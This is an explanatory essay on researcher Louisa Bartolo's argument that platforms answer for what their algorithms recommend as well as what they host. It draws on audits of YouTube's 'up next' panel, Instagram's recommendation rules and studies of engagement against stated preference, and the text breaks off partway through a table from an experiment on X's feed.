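# Louisa Bartolo on platforms' responsibility for what their algorithms recommend

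## Bartolo's argument: recommending is a different act from hosting

Louisa Bartolo is a researcher in media and platform governance, which covers how online platforms make rules for what happens on them and how governments regulate those platforms. She mainly studies recommender systems, software that uses data about people and items to suggest items a person has not explicitly asked for. She completed her PhD at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in December 2023 and, as a student, belonged to Australia's ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S). According to her ADM+S profile page, *Louisa Bartolo*, she studies recommendation on commercial platforms for entertainment and culture, and asks in her research, "What would it mean for platforms to nudge responsibly?"

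Bartolo has written much of her public work with others, including an audit of YouTube's recommendations with four QUT colleagues. Some of this work concerns other parts of platform policy. For instance, *Humour as an online safety issue* (Matamoros-Fernández, Bartolo and Troynar, 2023) looks at how platforms might deal better with humour. The traceable record of her views on recommendation runs from 2021 to 2023.

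Throughout her work, Bartolo distinguishes between hosting an item and recommending it. A platform hosts an item by storing it and leaving it available to anyone who looks for it, and recommends the item by showing it to someone who did not look for it. Bartolo is interested in what a platform owes the public when it recommends an item, including when nobody objects to the platform hosting it.

### How a recommender system works

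At ADM+S's *News and Media Symposium* (2021), where Bartolo also spoke, the computer scientist Jeffrey Chan of RMIT University explained how recommenders work. They use direct signals, such as a viewer's rating of a video, and indirect ones, such as how long the person watched, how long they stayed on a product page and what they searched for. The software then compares one person's record with everybody else's. If someone watches action films, and many people with a similar record also like romances, the software suggests a romance. Chan noted that this viewer may dislike romances, and that creators with smaller audiences may get less exposure than they should.

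The recommender then predicts engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments and watch time. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains that almost every social media recommender's primary objective is to rank the available items by how likely the user is to engage with them. YouTube estimates how long the person would watch each video. A suggestion the viewer ignores counts as zero minutes, and one the viewer abandons after a minute counts as one. Facebook uses a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments, with weights that set how much each one counts.

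The software then ranks the candidates by score and fills the screen from the top. Companies usually adjust the raw scores to push some kinds of content down and others up. Whatever the user does next becomes a new signal, and the cycle starts again.

### From removal to recommendation

Bartolo told the symposium in October 2021 that people had tended to think about content moderation, meaning a platform's rules and decisions about users' posts, "in terms of content removal". She called the debates over removal very important, but described a more recent shift in focus, which she said included her own research, to how platforms recommend and amplify content and move people's attention with "digital nudges".

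Bartolo's example was Amazon's bookshop. She reported that a book by Ben Shapiro, whom she described as a right-wing anti-feminist commentator, had for months been the number one bestseller in the shop's women's studies history category, and that the sequel was number two. Amazon suggested more of his books and similar writers to shoppers who clicked on either one. Bartolo was troubled by where the books appeared and what the shop suggested next, but she did not ask Amazon to stop selling them.

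Her other case was the live-streaming site Twitch, where the worry was instead that some streamers would be recommended too little. Twitch had said it wanted to give smaller streamers more visibility on its homepage, and at streamers' request it had introduced voluntary tags they could use to mark their identity. Bartolo planned to test how fair and how socially diverse the homepage recommendations were. A streamer whom Twitch hosts but seldom recommends may still have a complaint about recommendation, even though Twitch has removed nothing.

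Other writers draw a similar distinction, though their vocabulary varies. In a draft titled *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention V.2*, the philosopher Seth Lazar reserves "moderation" for the enforcement of content policies and uses "curation" for, roughly, amplification and demotion. Bartolo uses "moderation" more loosely. Discussing hate speech rules in *'Eyes wide open to the context of content'* (2021), she defined moderation policies as covering both what a company removes and what it makes less visible. Demotion therefore already counts as moderation for her, and recommendation extends a subject that people had defined too narrowly.

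### The argument in steps

Bartolo presents most of the parts of this argument in public texts but does not assemble them. The version below puts them in order and reconstructs the missing parts.

1. Places are few, so something must select. Bartolo and her co-authors state this outright. Matamoros-Fernández, Gray and colleagues (2021), in *What's "Up Next"?*, the YouTube audit, observe that the panel beside a video can show only between 4 and 60 suggestions, which makes a process of selection unavoidable. Arcamona, Bartolo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Tradeoffs in Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*, give a sense of the scale: watching everything then on YouTube would have taken more than 17,000 years.

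2. People set the criteria. Her co-written texts state this too, with a qualification. Arcamona and colleagues note that a team of people produces the code. Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues list developers' design choices and business practices among the influences on what a recommender puts out, but they also list built-in randomness, the tactics of video makers and the habits of audiences.

3. Selection moves attention. Bartolo said this in her own name in 2021. She added, using a term she credited to the philosopher Silvia Milano, that recommendations have "social externalities": a suggestion can satisfy the person who receives it and still impose a cost on others, for example by lowering the value people place on women.

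4. Whoever sets the criteria for a selection that affects other people must be able to justify it to them. This is reconstruction. Bartolo's question about nudging responsibly takes some such principle for granted, and without it the argument describes how platforms work and never arrives at a duty.

5. A good reason for hosting an item is not yet a good reason for recommending it. This is reconstruction as well, although the Amazon example makes little sense without it. A book that stays on sale takes no other book's place. A book at the top of a short list does.

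It follows that a platform answers for what it recommends even where it is right to host it.

YouTube's history supports the claim about criteria, which may seem the weakest because outcomes depend so heavily on users. Until 2012, Narayanan recounts, the company optimised for click rate, and clickbait thumbnails spread across the site. It then switched to watch time. Users supplied the clicks in both periods, but the company decided how much those clicks counted in its recommendations.

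A harder difficulty is that, according to Arcamona and colleagues, even the developers can't always predict the exact outputs. It would be odd to blame an engineer for one strange suggestion that nobody could have foreseen, but the engineer's employer can review the past month's suggestions and change the criteria. So the argument is more convincing about criteria and patterns than about single recommendations. Bartolo seems to have seen it this way too. Asked about transparency at the ADM+S symposium, she said she was less interested in exactly how an algorithm works than in the patterns researchers can observe in its outputs over time.

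Separating hosting from recommending also makes it easy to underestimate what a speaker loses when a platform stops recommending a post but leaves it up. Narayanan's Knight First Amendment Institute essay includes a simulation of a post spreading through a network as users reshare it. Cutting the chance that each user sees the post by 10 per cent barely changed its reach, but cutting it by 20 per cent reduced its reach tenfold. The model is deliberately simple and its exact figures don't matter, but it reasonably suggests that reach can drop suddenly. If placement matters as much as Bartolo thinks, withholding it can have nearly the same effect as removing the post, and a platform owes reasons for that decision too.

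### "Moments of choice" and editorial choice

Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues borrow the term "moments of choice" from the media scholar Bernhard Rieder to describe the points where human decisions enter an algorithm. The software behind the "up next" panel combines a video's popularity and freshness with its fit to the viewer, the variety of the list and the standing of the source. Each factor reflects a decision someone at the company made about what makes a good recommendation.

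"Editorial choice" is a gloss rather than Bartolo's own phrase, though others do draw the comparison. *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* (2025), published on the OECD's AI policy site, likens a recommender to a personalised newspaper editor for each user. The comparison holds at the level of policy, because a newspaper decides what kind of story belongs on its front page and YouTube, in effect, does the same. It fails for single items, because an editor reads a story before running it and can explain why it was chosen, while the people who build a recommender set criteria that sort millions of videos none of them will ever watch. Rieder's term fits better because it locates the choice in the design without implying that anyone approved a particular video.

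Morally, a platform answers for its recommendations if it must justify them and change them when the justification fails. Legal liability is a separate matter, which depends on the consequences a given law attaches to recommending. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, which came before the US Supreme Court in 2023, the plaintiffs argued that recommender systems differ from search engines because search engines only supply material users have requested. The EU's Digital Services Act instead obliges the largest platforms to manage systemic risks continuously, including by modifying their recommender systems where necessary, as the DSA Observatory's *Reclaiming the Algorithm* (2026) explains. This duty to reduce foreseeable risk can apply without anyone deciding who is to blame for a particular recommendation. Bartolo's argument depends on neither approach and, if sound, holds even in a country with no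 law on the subject.

### Instagram's two sets of rules

Instagram's rules make this distinction in practice. Its Community Guidelines apply to everything on the platform and set out what nobody may post. Its Recommendation Guidelines are stricter and apply only to content that Instagram suggests from accounts a user does not follow. They describe low-quality, objectionable or sensitive material that the company aims not to recommend, even to users whose behaviour suggests they want it. Instagram gives a reason close to Bartolo's, that users might never encounter this material if Instagram did not recommend it. The stricter guidelines do not cover posts from accounts a user follows, but Instagram may still place those posts lower in the feed, for example when its software predicts a breach of the Community Guidelines that no reviewer has confirmed.

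This account comes from the 2023 article by Arcamona and colleagues, which Bartolo wrote with three Meta employees: Liz Arcamona (then Instagram's director of product policy), Yvonne Lee and Sarah Shirazyan. It grew out of a session the four hosted that year at RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology. The collaboration involved no payment. Meta financially supports Lawfare, which published the article, but according to the authors' note the piece went through Lawfare's standard submissions process independently. The Instagram team alone wrote the section on Instagram, and all four authors contributed equally to the rest.

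The detailed description of the two sets of rules therefore comes from the company itself. Bartolo did co-write the introduction, which mentions more briefly that Instagram and other platforms make some content, such as sensationalist or misleading posts, ineligible for recommendation however much engagement it attracts. This is decent evidence that a large platform treats hosting and recommending as separate decisions on paper, but it doesn't show whether the software follows the stricter guidelines. The company may also have written them without accepting any duty to the public, since the Instagram team also explains that hiding content likely to upset users or put off advertisers is in the platform's interest.

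### The objection from search

In *What's the Difference Between Search and Recommendation?*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) argue that search and recommendation both rank items and differ in degree, not in kind. They therefore reject as too simple the idea that nobody asked for a recommendation, which gives the distinction between recommending and hosting much of its intuitive appeal. They place dozens of real products along five scales: how explicit the user's signals are, how personalised the results are, how much the system tries out new things on the user, how open the stock of items is, and how much weight the system gives an item's content relative to the engagement it attracts.

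YouTube's features span much of the first scale. Its search results depend mostly on the words a user types, and its homepage mostly on past behaviour. "Up next" draws on both past behaviour and the video now playing, which serves as a kind of request. Stray and colleagues ask whether someone who joins a Facebook group where bad medical advice often circulates has "asked" to see it. They add that search also involves value judgements, such as what to show a person looking for advice about abortion, or how to rank competing sellers fairly on Amazon. Arcamona and colleagues concede that when a query has no perfect match, the results could also count as recommendations.

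In a partial reply, Narayanan writes that a platform has almost complete control over what it recommends, whereas the search term constrains search results fairly tightly. This is a difference of degree, but responsibility also comes in degrees, and it is reasonable to expect more of a company where it has more control.

A more direct reply is that Stray and colleagues blur the line between search and recommendation, while Bartolo's argument depends on the difference between storing an item and deciding where to show it. Her Amazon example included a bestseller list, which is neither a search result nor a personalised suggestion. If search engines also select what to show, they too have selections to justify, and her argument extends to them.

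The objection is partly right, though. On a platform with millions of items, "available to anyone who looks" in practice means available through search, and search results are ranked. Stray and colleagues mention podcast apps that are open to anyone, but where hosted shows without an established reputation rank so low that nobody sees them. Hosting and recommending are therefore better understood as two decisions about the same item than as two separate services, and placement is a matter of degree, ranging from returning the exact title someone typed to playing a video automatically when the last one ends. Instagram draws the line at the accounts a user has chosen to follow. A rule needs a line somewhere, and this one is easy to apply, but a user who followed an account years ago and forgot about it has not asked for today's post in any strong sense.

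## What an audit of YouTube's "up next" recommendations found

In an algorithm audit, researchers choose inputs to a platform and record its outputs from outside to learn what it actually recommends. Bartolo and her four QUT colleagues audited YouTube's "up next" panel in March and April 2020, about a year after YouTube announced changes to its recommendations.

### What YouTube said it had changed

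In January 2019 YouTube said it now drew suggestions from a wider set of topics, because viewers had complained about endless cookie videos after watching a single recipe. It also said it would begin recommending fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer that could harmfully misinform people, such as those promoting fake cures. These videos would stay on the site and could still appear in search results and in recommendations to a channel's subscribers. YouTube was applying a stricter standard to what it recommended than to what it hosted, much as Instagram does.

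The company also promised to promote what it calls authoritative sources, which it had favoured for news queries since 2017. In June 2019, it announced in *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* that someone watching a borderline video might now see more suggestions from top news channels beside it.

That December, YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported that Americans were spending 70 per cent less time on borderline and harmful videos that YouTube had recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. According to the post, outside evaluators rate videos against public guidelines, with up to nine opinions on each, and YouTube uses their ratings to build software that identifies such videos. Researchers outside the company had little public data to check the 70 per cent figure against.

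### Following the chain

Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues searched YouTube once a day, from 7 March to 22 April 2020, for "coronavirus", "feminism" and "beauty". They expected YouTube to promote authoritative sources in response to "coronavirus". They chose "feminism" because it is a highly contentious subject on YouTube, and "beauty" as a comparison that enters mainstream politics less often.

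For each query they took the 20 newest results. They recorded the top five suggestions beside each of those videos (step 1), then the top five beside each suggested video (step 2), and then did the same once more (step 3). The numbers grow quickly:

- Step 1: 20 × 5 = 100 recommendations
- Step 2: 100 × 5 = 500
- Step 3: 500 × 5 = 2,500

That is up to 3,100 recommendations a day for each query, or 145,700 over the 47 days. The collection stopped because YouTube changed its API, the interface outside software uses to request data, and the researchers could no longer search for new uploads in real time.

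They then listed the ten videos and ten channels that YouTube recommended most each day at each step, leaving out anything recommended only once that day. They gave the most weight to step 1, since viewers are most likely to watch those videos.

### Many videos, few channels

The table gives the share of these leading videos and channels that YouTube recommended on two or more days at step 1.

| Query | Videos | Channels |
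|---|---|---|
| Coronavirus | 5.7% (16 of 281) | 49.4% (39 of 79) |
| Feminism | 11.9% (17 of 143) | 23.8% (30 of 126) |
| Beauty | 20% (17 of 85) | 31.4% (22 of 70) |

A leading coronavirus video usually made the list for only one day, while half of the leading channels made it again. YouTube had promised more varied suggestions, and the videos did vary, but they came from a fairly stable group of publishers, so viewers got less variety in sources than the number of videos would imply.

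Part of this gap arises because a channel returns to the list whenever any of its videos does, so channels will nearly always repeat more often than single videos. The gap should also be widest for publishers that upload constantly, such as news outlets. Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues describe the recurring channels as receiving a "visibility boost", but the figures alone can't establish this, because a channel that uploads a great deal may recur without any boost. Recommendations were still clearly concentrated, and most of the leading channels had more than 100,000 subscribers, a level reached by fewer than 1 per cent of all YouTube channels.

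### Coronavirus, feminism and beauty

For "coronavirus", YouTube recommended NBC News more than any other channel at every step. Sixteen of the top 20 channels at step 1 were news outlets or news programmes, and the other four were three American comedy shows and the White House. The World Health Organization (WHO) and the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) were absent at all three steps, although the WHO's channel was active and YouTube was urging video makers to rely on both bodies. YouTube had not strictly broken a promise, because its December 2019 post spoke of surfacing public health institutions in search results, but in "up next" it largely treated big news companies as the authorities on the pandemic.

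Those companies were not always reliable. Fox News, which YouTube had named as an authoritative source, rose from 17th place at step 1 to seventh at step 3. According to research cited by Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues, Fox News played an important part in spreading misinformation about the virus. YouTube also recommended an interview with Judy Mikovits, the discredited scientist behind the "Plandemic" conspiracy video, 12 times over two days at step 1.

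"Feminism" produced a more mixed list, with lecture channels, news outlets and entertainment. It also included several Indian channels, probably because of a dispute over the actress Neha Dhupia's comments about violence against women. None of the top 20 channels at any step described itself as feminist. The first that did, a South Korean channel, came 37th at step 2.

Joe Rogan's podcast channel, which a critic quoted in the study accuses of laundering bad ideas, rose from 16th at step 1 to second at steps 2 and 3. It was recommended 7 times at step 1 and 286 times at step 3, about 41 times as many. Step 3 can hold at most 25 times as many recommendations as step 1, so the channel's share must have grown too, though from a very small base.

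No news outlet reached the top 20 for "beauty". Craft and "life hack" channels that the researchers trace to one company, TheSoul Publishing, took eight or nine of the 20 places at each step.

### Where the tables and the summary part ways

Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues write in their discussion that anti-feminist creators native to YouTube "dominated" the recommendations for "feminism" across steps, but their tables support a weaker claim. TEDx Talks led the channel list at every step, with 696 recommendations to Rogan's 286 at step 3. PeepOye Fame, the highest placed of the anti-feminist creators they name, came sixth, fifth and 13th at successive steps. Sahil Chhikara, another of their examples, reached the top 20 only at step 2, in 17th place.

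The lists of individual videos fit the summary better, at least in the middle of the chain. Three of the top five videos at step 2 were about the Dhupia dispute, and at least some seemed to mock her. The other two featured Jordan Peterson, who criticises the existence of women's studies departments in one of them.

Several of the most recommended videos had nothing to do with feminism. At step 1, the top video was a singing contest with the actress Anna Kendrick, and the third was a lecture on the dangers of mobile phone radiation. At step 3, a compilation of funny talent show acts came first, and talks on learning a language and losing weight came fourth and fifth. For "beauty", an unrelated video of cooking tricks likewise came first at all three steps. The tables are better evidence that feminist channels were missing than that anti-feminist ones dominated.

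Some of this drift probably has little to do with the subject of the search. In *Auditing Entertainment Traps on YouTube*, Huang and Yang (2024) analysed about 1.7 million pairs, each consisting of a video and its first "up next" suggestion, which other researchers had collected in 2019 without any viewing history. Huang and Yang estimated that YouTube was about three times as likely to recommend entertainment as news. A chain of recommendations that starts from a political video can therefore easily end at a talent show. Something similar may happen on Shorts, YouTube's feed of brief videos. *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) refers to research on short-video platforms that found rapid drift from controversial starting videos to apolitical ones.

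### Why the subjects differed

Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues infer that YouTube, under political and social pressure, intervenes heavily on subjects it considers important and factual, such as vaccination and elections, and less on others, such as gender and beauty. A December 2019 post by YouTube supports the general point. In it, the company wrote that relevance, newness and popularity are most helpful for music and entertainment, but that the quality of information matters much more than engagement for news, science and history. YouTube did not say which group feminism falls into, so that placement remains an inference.

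The recommendations are weaker evidence for this policy than the post is. In March 2020 the virus was the biggest news story in the world, and news outlets might well have topped a list that started from the newest videos even if YouTube had done nothing. The policy is still what matters for Bartolo's argument, because deciding which subjects get a quality check and which are left to popularity is a choice of criteria.

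The researchers also suggest that "feminism" may suffer from a data void, meaning that the search topic has little good content and motivated actors can fill the gap. They offer this tentatively, alongside audiences' viewing habits, as a possible explanation. They did not measure how many feminist videos were available, and they mention popular feminist channels active on the site, which makes a simple shortage less likely.

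Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at supply in *Empire Amplifier*, a study of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, where many parents feared that the site was encouraging their children to speak Russian instead of Kyrgyz. The researchers programmed automated viewers to watch ten videos each and then browse for eight steps. Viewers that started with Russian children's videos received mostly Russian suggestions throughout. Those that started with Kyrgyz children's videos at first received more suggestions in Kyrgyz than of any other kind, but by the eighth step English videos and videos without words each outnumbered Kyrgyz ones.

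YouTube had plenty of children's videos in Kyrgyz, with more than 1,300 hours on two channels alone. A group of videos can evidently become less common in recommendations even when many are available. Relative supply may still matter, because there could be many times more videos in Russian, and Escher and colleagues accept that the proportion of videos in each language is a possible cause.

### What the 2020 data cannot show

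The largest gap in the "up next" study, as its authors acknowledge, is personalisation. Their software carried no cookies, so it never received the "recommended for you" videos that YouTube picks using a person's history. In *Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) illustrate what such a design misses. They ran 160 automated accounts. Half mainly watched categories more popular with men, such as sports and gaming, and half mainly watched categories more popular with women, such as style. All of them also watched some political news. In the last 50 of 150 steps, politics made up 17.2 per cent of recommendations to the female-coded accounts and 13.4 per cent to the male-coded ones. The male-coded accounts saw relatively more about crime and defence, and the female-coded ones more about international affairs. An audit without viewing histories would not detect these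 modest differences.

Even a record of what someone watches on YouTube may not capture everything that influences their recommendations. Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026), in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube*, sent automated browsers to news articles on other websites and then back to YouTube. Where the browser allowed tracking, the recommended videos became more similar to known false claims, by 0.0134 on a measure where 1 means the closest possible match. They found no such increase in a browser that blocked tracking. The result is preliminary and the effect is tiny, so it is mainly a reason for further tests.

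Other limits come from how Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues collected their data. They used one Australian internet address, which helps explain why *60 Minutes Australia* ranked so high for "coronavirus" and probably why so many sources were in English. They also sorted search results by upload date, so their chains began with the newest videos, which are not necessarily the ones people usually open.

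They also set out to describe patterns, not to identify causes, so they cannot separate the effect of YouTube's design from the tactics of video makers or the behaviour of audiences. They have no comparable data from before 2019, so although they can show that YouTube was still recommending misleading videos in 2020, they cannot tell whether it was recommending fewer than before. Their findings are consistent with the company's 70 per cent figure, which measures viewing time in the United States.

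### Audits published since 2025

The "up next" study describes YouTube's recommendations as they were in early 2020. More recent audits cover other subjects, so they can show whether similar patterns recur but not where a search for "feminism" would lead today.

In *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues analysed data from the 2022 French presidential campaign. In more than 12,000 sessions, automated viewers with no history opened YouTube's French news section, watched a random video and let autoplay choose the next four. Between the first and fifth steps, recommendations of established news outlets fell from about 210,000 to 150,000, while those of creators native to YouTube rose from 51,000 to 65,000. In the coronavirus recommendation chains of 2020, news outlets had held the top places at every step. The 2022 figures show a drift towards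 native creators, but established outlets still received more than twice as many recommendations at the fifth step. Figeac and colleagues nonetheless conclude that YouTube favours native creators over established journalism, though they acknowledge that they cannot tell how far the initial distribution reflects the supply of videos.

The audit's political totals need more caution because they conflict with its other numbers. The researchers counted about 595,000 recommendations of far-left and far-right politicians, against roughly 1,400 for the centre and the moderate left and right. But they classed all these politicians as native creators, and their other numbers allow for only about 300,000 recommendations of native creators in total.

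Jung, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *MythTriage*, come closest to the method of the 2021 study. In December 2024, they searched for opioids and addiction treatments without personalisation. They followed the top four recommendations through five levels and collected about 343,000 links. Clinical experts helped them define eight myths, such as that treating addiction with medication merely replaces one drug with another, and language models labelled most of the videos.

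Nearly 20 per cent of the search results supported a myth. For kratom, a drug that promoters falsely describe as a safe alternative to opioids, 36 per cent supported a myth and only 22 per cent opposed one. When a video supported a myth, 12.7 per cent of its first-level recommendations led to another that did, and the share rose to 22 per cent at deeper levels. YouTube had said in 2019 that accuracy should count for more than engagement on this kind of medical subject.

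## Do recommendations only reflect what users want?

If an audit shows that YouTube recommends some channels far more than others, the company can reply that its software learned those patterns from its users. By this argument, if more people click on Joe Rogan than on feminist lecturers, the recommendations reflect their taste, and critics should direct their complaint at the audience. Bartolo and her colleagues could not test this argument in their YouTube audit, which used no viewing histories.

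### The case for demand

The defence starts from revealed preference, economists' idea that people show what they want by what they do. Arcamona and colleagues accept a version of this idea, treating a decision to engage with an item as a strong sign that the person gets real value from it. They also point out that news organisations judge their own work by views and clicks. Some users click strategically to teach the software what to show them.

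A recommender that ignored taste would be useless. *Beyond Personalization* (2019), which argues for considering other groups as well as users, acknowledges that people would stop using a recommender if they thought it missed their interests. According to Arcamona and colleagues, before Instagram ranked its feed, people missed 70 per cent of posts, including almost half of those from their close connections.

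Mark Sanderson, a professor of information retrieval at RMIT, gave an example of this defence at the ADM+S symposium in 2021. When George W. Bush was president, a search for "miserable failure" returned the White House website as the top result. Sanderson asked the man in charge of the algorithm whether that was right, and he answered, "it's what the internet wants". Sanderson added that nobody would hear this from a search engine company today. The result may have reflected what people who publish links wanted more than what people who search wanted, because search engines rank a page partly by the words other sites use when linking to it.

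### Who watches extreme videos

Matamoros-Fernández and colleagues cite the published 2020 version of Ledwich and Zaitsev's *Algorithmic Extremism* (2019) for the view that people find far-right videos mostly through their own searches. But Ledwich and Zaitsev collected the recommendations that YouTube gave an anonymous account with no viewing history, across 816 channels that covered politics, and did not track anyone's searches. YouTube favoured mainstream outlets and sent almost no traffic to conspiracy channels or to those promoting white identity. Ledwich and Zaitsev concluded that the people who make and watch radicalising videos are responsible for them.

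Their data suggest that YouTube was not pushing newcomers towards extremism in 2019, but they don't fit well with the claim that recommendations only reflect what users want. If YouTube steers viewers of conspiracy videos towards Fox News, it is not simply giving them more of what they chose.

*Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence for the defence. In the study, 1,181 Americans let a browser extension record what they watched on YouTube and what it recommended to them between July and December 2020. Only 6 per cent watched anything from a channel on the researchers' list of extremist channels, and 0.6 per cent accounted for 80 per cent of the time spent on these channels. About 85 per cent of the views came from people who subscribed to at least one of these channels. Nearly half of the views followed a visit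 to a page outside YouTube, and YouTube search was a less common route than for mainstream news.

Chen and colleagues also counted "rabbit holes", in which someone follows a recommendation to a more extreme type of channel without subscribing to any channel of that type. They found these cases in 0.01 per cent of video visits, among 3 per cent of participants.

Most of these viewers evidently wanted what they watched, at least by 2020. YouTube helped them find more, since 41 per cent of the suggestions beside an extremist channel's video led to another extremist channel. Chen and colleagues also think YouTube's 2019 changes may explain why they found so few rabbit holes. If they are right, YouTube changed what people saw without any change in their tastes. The 2020 data also cannot show how subscribers first found these channels.

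### A satisfied user and a social cost

In her own reply, Bartolo doesn't dispute that users get what they want. Her thesis title, listed by ADM+S, begins, "You might like this, but at what cost?" She means the cost to other people, which she calls a "social externality", following Silvia Milano.

Milano, Taddeo and Floridi, in *Ethical Aspects of Multi-stakeholder Recommendation Systems*, distinguish four groups with a stake in a recommendation: the users who receive it, the providers of the items, the platform and society. They give the example of a route that software often recommends, whose popularity affects a wildlife reserve. This can happen even if every visitor is delighted with the route. Similarly, a recommender that helps spread vaccine misinformation can weaken the protection of a whole population, including people who never saw it.

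This reply is most persuasive where the harm can be measured, as with vaccination rates. A fall in how much people value women, Bartolo's own example, is much harder to measure, and many of Shapiro's readers would deny that his books cause one. Bartolo's point shows that user satisfaction alone does not justify a platform's recommendations, but a critic still has to show that a particular pattern of recommendations does harm.

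### How a one-click lead grows

Another reply is that clicks may not measure demand accurately. Arcamona and colleagues warn that ranking by engagement can entrench popularity, because popular creators get more exposure, which brings more engagement and then more exposure.

An invented example shows how this can happen without any difference in quality. Two equally good videos have 11 and 10 clicks. The platform gives the leader the top slot, which 30 per cent of viewers click whatever it contains, and gives the other video a lower slot, which 10 per cent click. After 1,000 viewers:

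- Top slot: 11 + (0.30 × 1,000) = 311 clicks
- Lower slot: 10 + (0.10 × 1,000) = 110 clicks

The first video's lead has grown from one click to 201, and its share of all clicks has risen from 52 to 74 per cent. Someone reading only the totals would conclude that viewers strongly prefer it. If the second video had started one click ahead, the same viewers would have appeared to prefer that one.

The platform could prevent this by swapping the videos' positions after 500 viewers. Each would then gain 200 clicks, finishing on 211 and 210. Real videos differ in quality, and viewers may abandon a bad one wherever it appears, so popularity is rarely this arbitrary. But the example shows that a company has to decide how to correct for placement before it can treat clicks as evidence of what users prefer. Arcamona and colleagues suggest also ranking for diversity, novelty and fairness, though they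 note that these goals have their own difficulties.

Ranking also affects what people make. Arcamona and colleagues point out that creators learn what the software rewards and produce more of it. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) treats extremism on YouTube as a product of both what viewers seek and what the platform encourages creators to supply. Viewers can choose only among the videos that exist, and past rankings helped determine which ones people made.

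### Clicks against surveys

People also click on things they later wish they had skipped. Arcamona and colleagues distinguish short-term interests from the preferences people would endorse on reflection. They report that Instagram's surveys often show users do not find clickbait worthwhile, even when they engage with it heavily. Facebook asks users whether a post was worth their time, and YouTube asks them to rate videos from one to five stars.

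In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared what Twitter's algorithm recommended with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

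Overall, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, by 0.06 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely answers vary). For political tweets, they preferred the newest ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger and more hostility towards political opponents. Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm on, so for political tweets, time spent and stated preference favoured different selections. The differences are modest, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that engagement simply reveals what people want.

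Ranking by what users say they want also has problems. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by users' stated preferences, anger fell, but the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to re-rank, so a platform with more to choose from might do better. But even on reflection, a person can want to read insults about other people. Surveys can give a more accurate measure of what users want, but they don't answer Bartolo's objection about harm to society.

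### Do companies only chase engagement?

Arcamona and colleagues, three of whom worked for Meta, argue that it is too simple to assume, as critics of platforms often do, that companies maximise engagement whatever the harm. Recommenders also use an item's subject, its freshness and survey answers, and a company has to keep giving users a good experience if it wants to last. According to the Instagram team, the app's goal is to create value for users, not to keep them on it as long as possible. Instagram's Stories feature favours close friends, its Explore page gives more weight to popularity, and its Reels video feed relies partly on surveys about what people find entertaining.

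Meta's employees are well placed to know which signals Instagram uses, and their list is believable. Their account of the company's motives deserves more caution. The article does not give the weight of each signal, so survey answers could matter a lot or very little. The article is also hard to reconcile with Narayanan's account, in which predicted engagement is the main objective of almost every social media recommender.

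Even if the article is right, it undermines the demand defence. A company cannot claim that it only passes on what users want if it balances clicks against surveys and advertisers' concerns, and refuses to recommend some posts however many people engage with them.

### The women's studies bestseller list

Amazon's bookshop is a harder case for Bartolo, because a bestseller list records demand. Amazon did not make people buy the two Ben Shapiro books she found at the top of the women's studies history list. If it had quietly removed them while they were outselling everything else in the category, the list would have been false.

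But the sales figures do not explain why the books were in that category. Overland's *Before ChatGPT, there was Rekognition* describes how Amazon's classification and moderation algorithms determine where books appear in its shop. Bartolo did not say whether the publisher, Amazon's software or both had put Shapiro's book there. The placement matters because a book with a large general readership can top almost any small category that includes it. Thousands of people may have bought Shapiro's book without looking for women's history. The list would then be misleading about what readers of women's history want, even though its sales figures were accurate.

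Amazon also chose to display a bestseller list to people browsing the subject, when it could have led with, say, a selection by historians. It then chose to suggest more of Shapiro's books, and books by similar writers, to anyone who clicked. Those suggestions may well have followed other shoppers' behaviour, but Amazon decided to use that behaviour to determine what people browsing women's studies saw next. So the company bears little responsibility for the sales, more for the category if it controlled it, and most for displaying the list and making the suggestions.

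It is less clear what Amazon should have shown instead. When asked about diversity at the symposium, Bartolo borrowed the phrase "diversity with a mission" from Natali Helberger, who studies news recommenders. Bartolo argued that a platform has to say what its variety is for, since nobody would want an even split between accurate and anti-vaccine content. For culture, she said the questions to ask are about social justice, inclusion and representation. Many of Shapiro's readers would reject those aims, and Arcamona and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about whose voices platforms should promote on contested social issues. But ranking by sales does not avoid the disagreement, because it also favours certain voices, those with the most buyers.

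### An experiment on X

This leaves open how much a platform's design matters once people with their own tastes are using it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested this in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (*Nature*, 2026). In the summer of 2023, they paid active American users of X, formerly Twitter, to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either the algorithmic one or a chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. The company was not involved. Of the 4,965 people who finished, about a quarter had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

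The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between people who switched feeds and similar people who stayed where they were.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
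| Held an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

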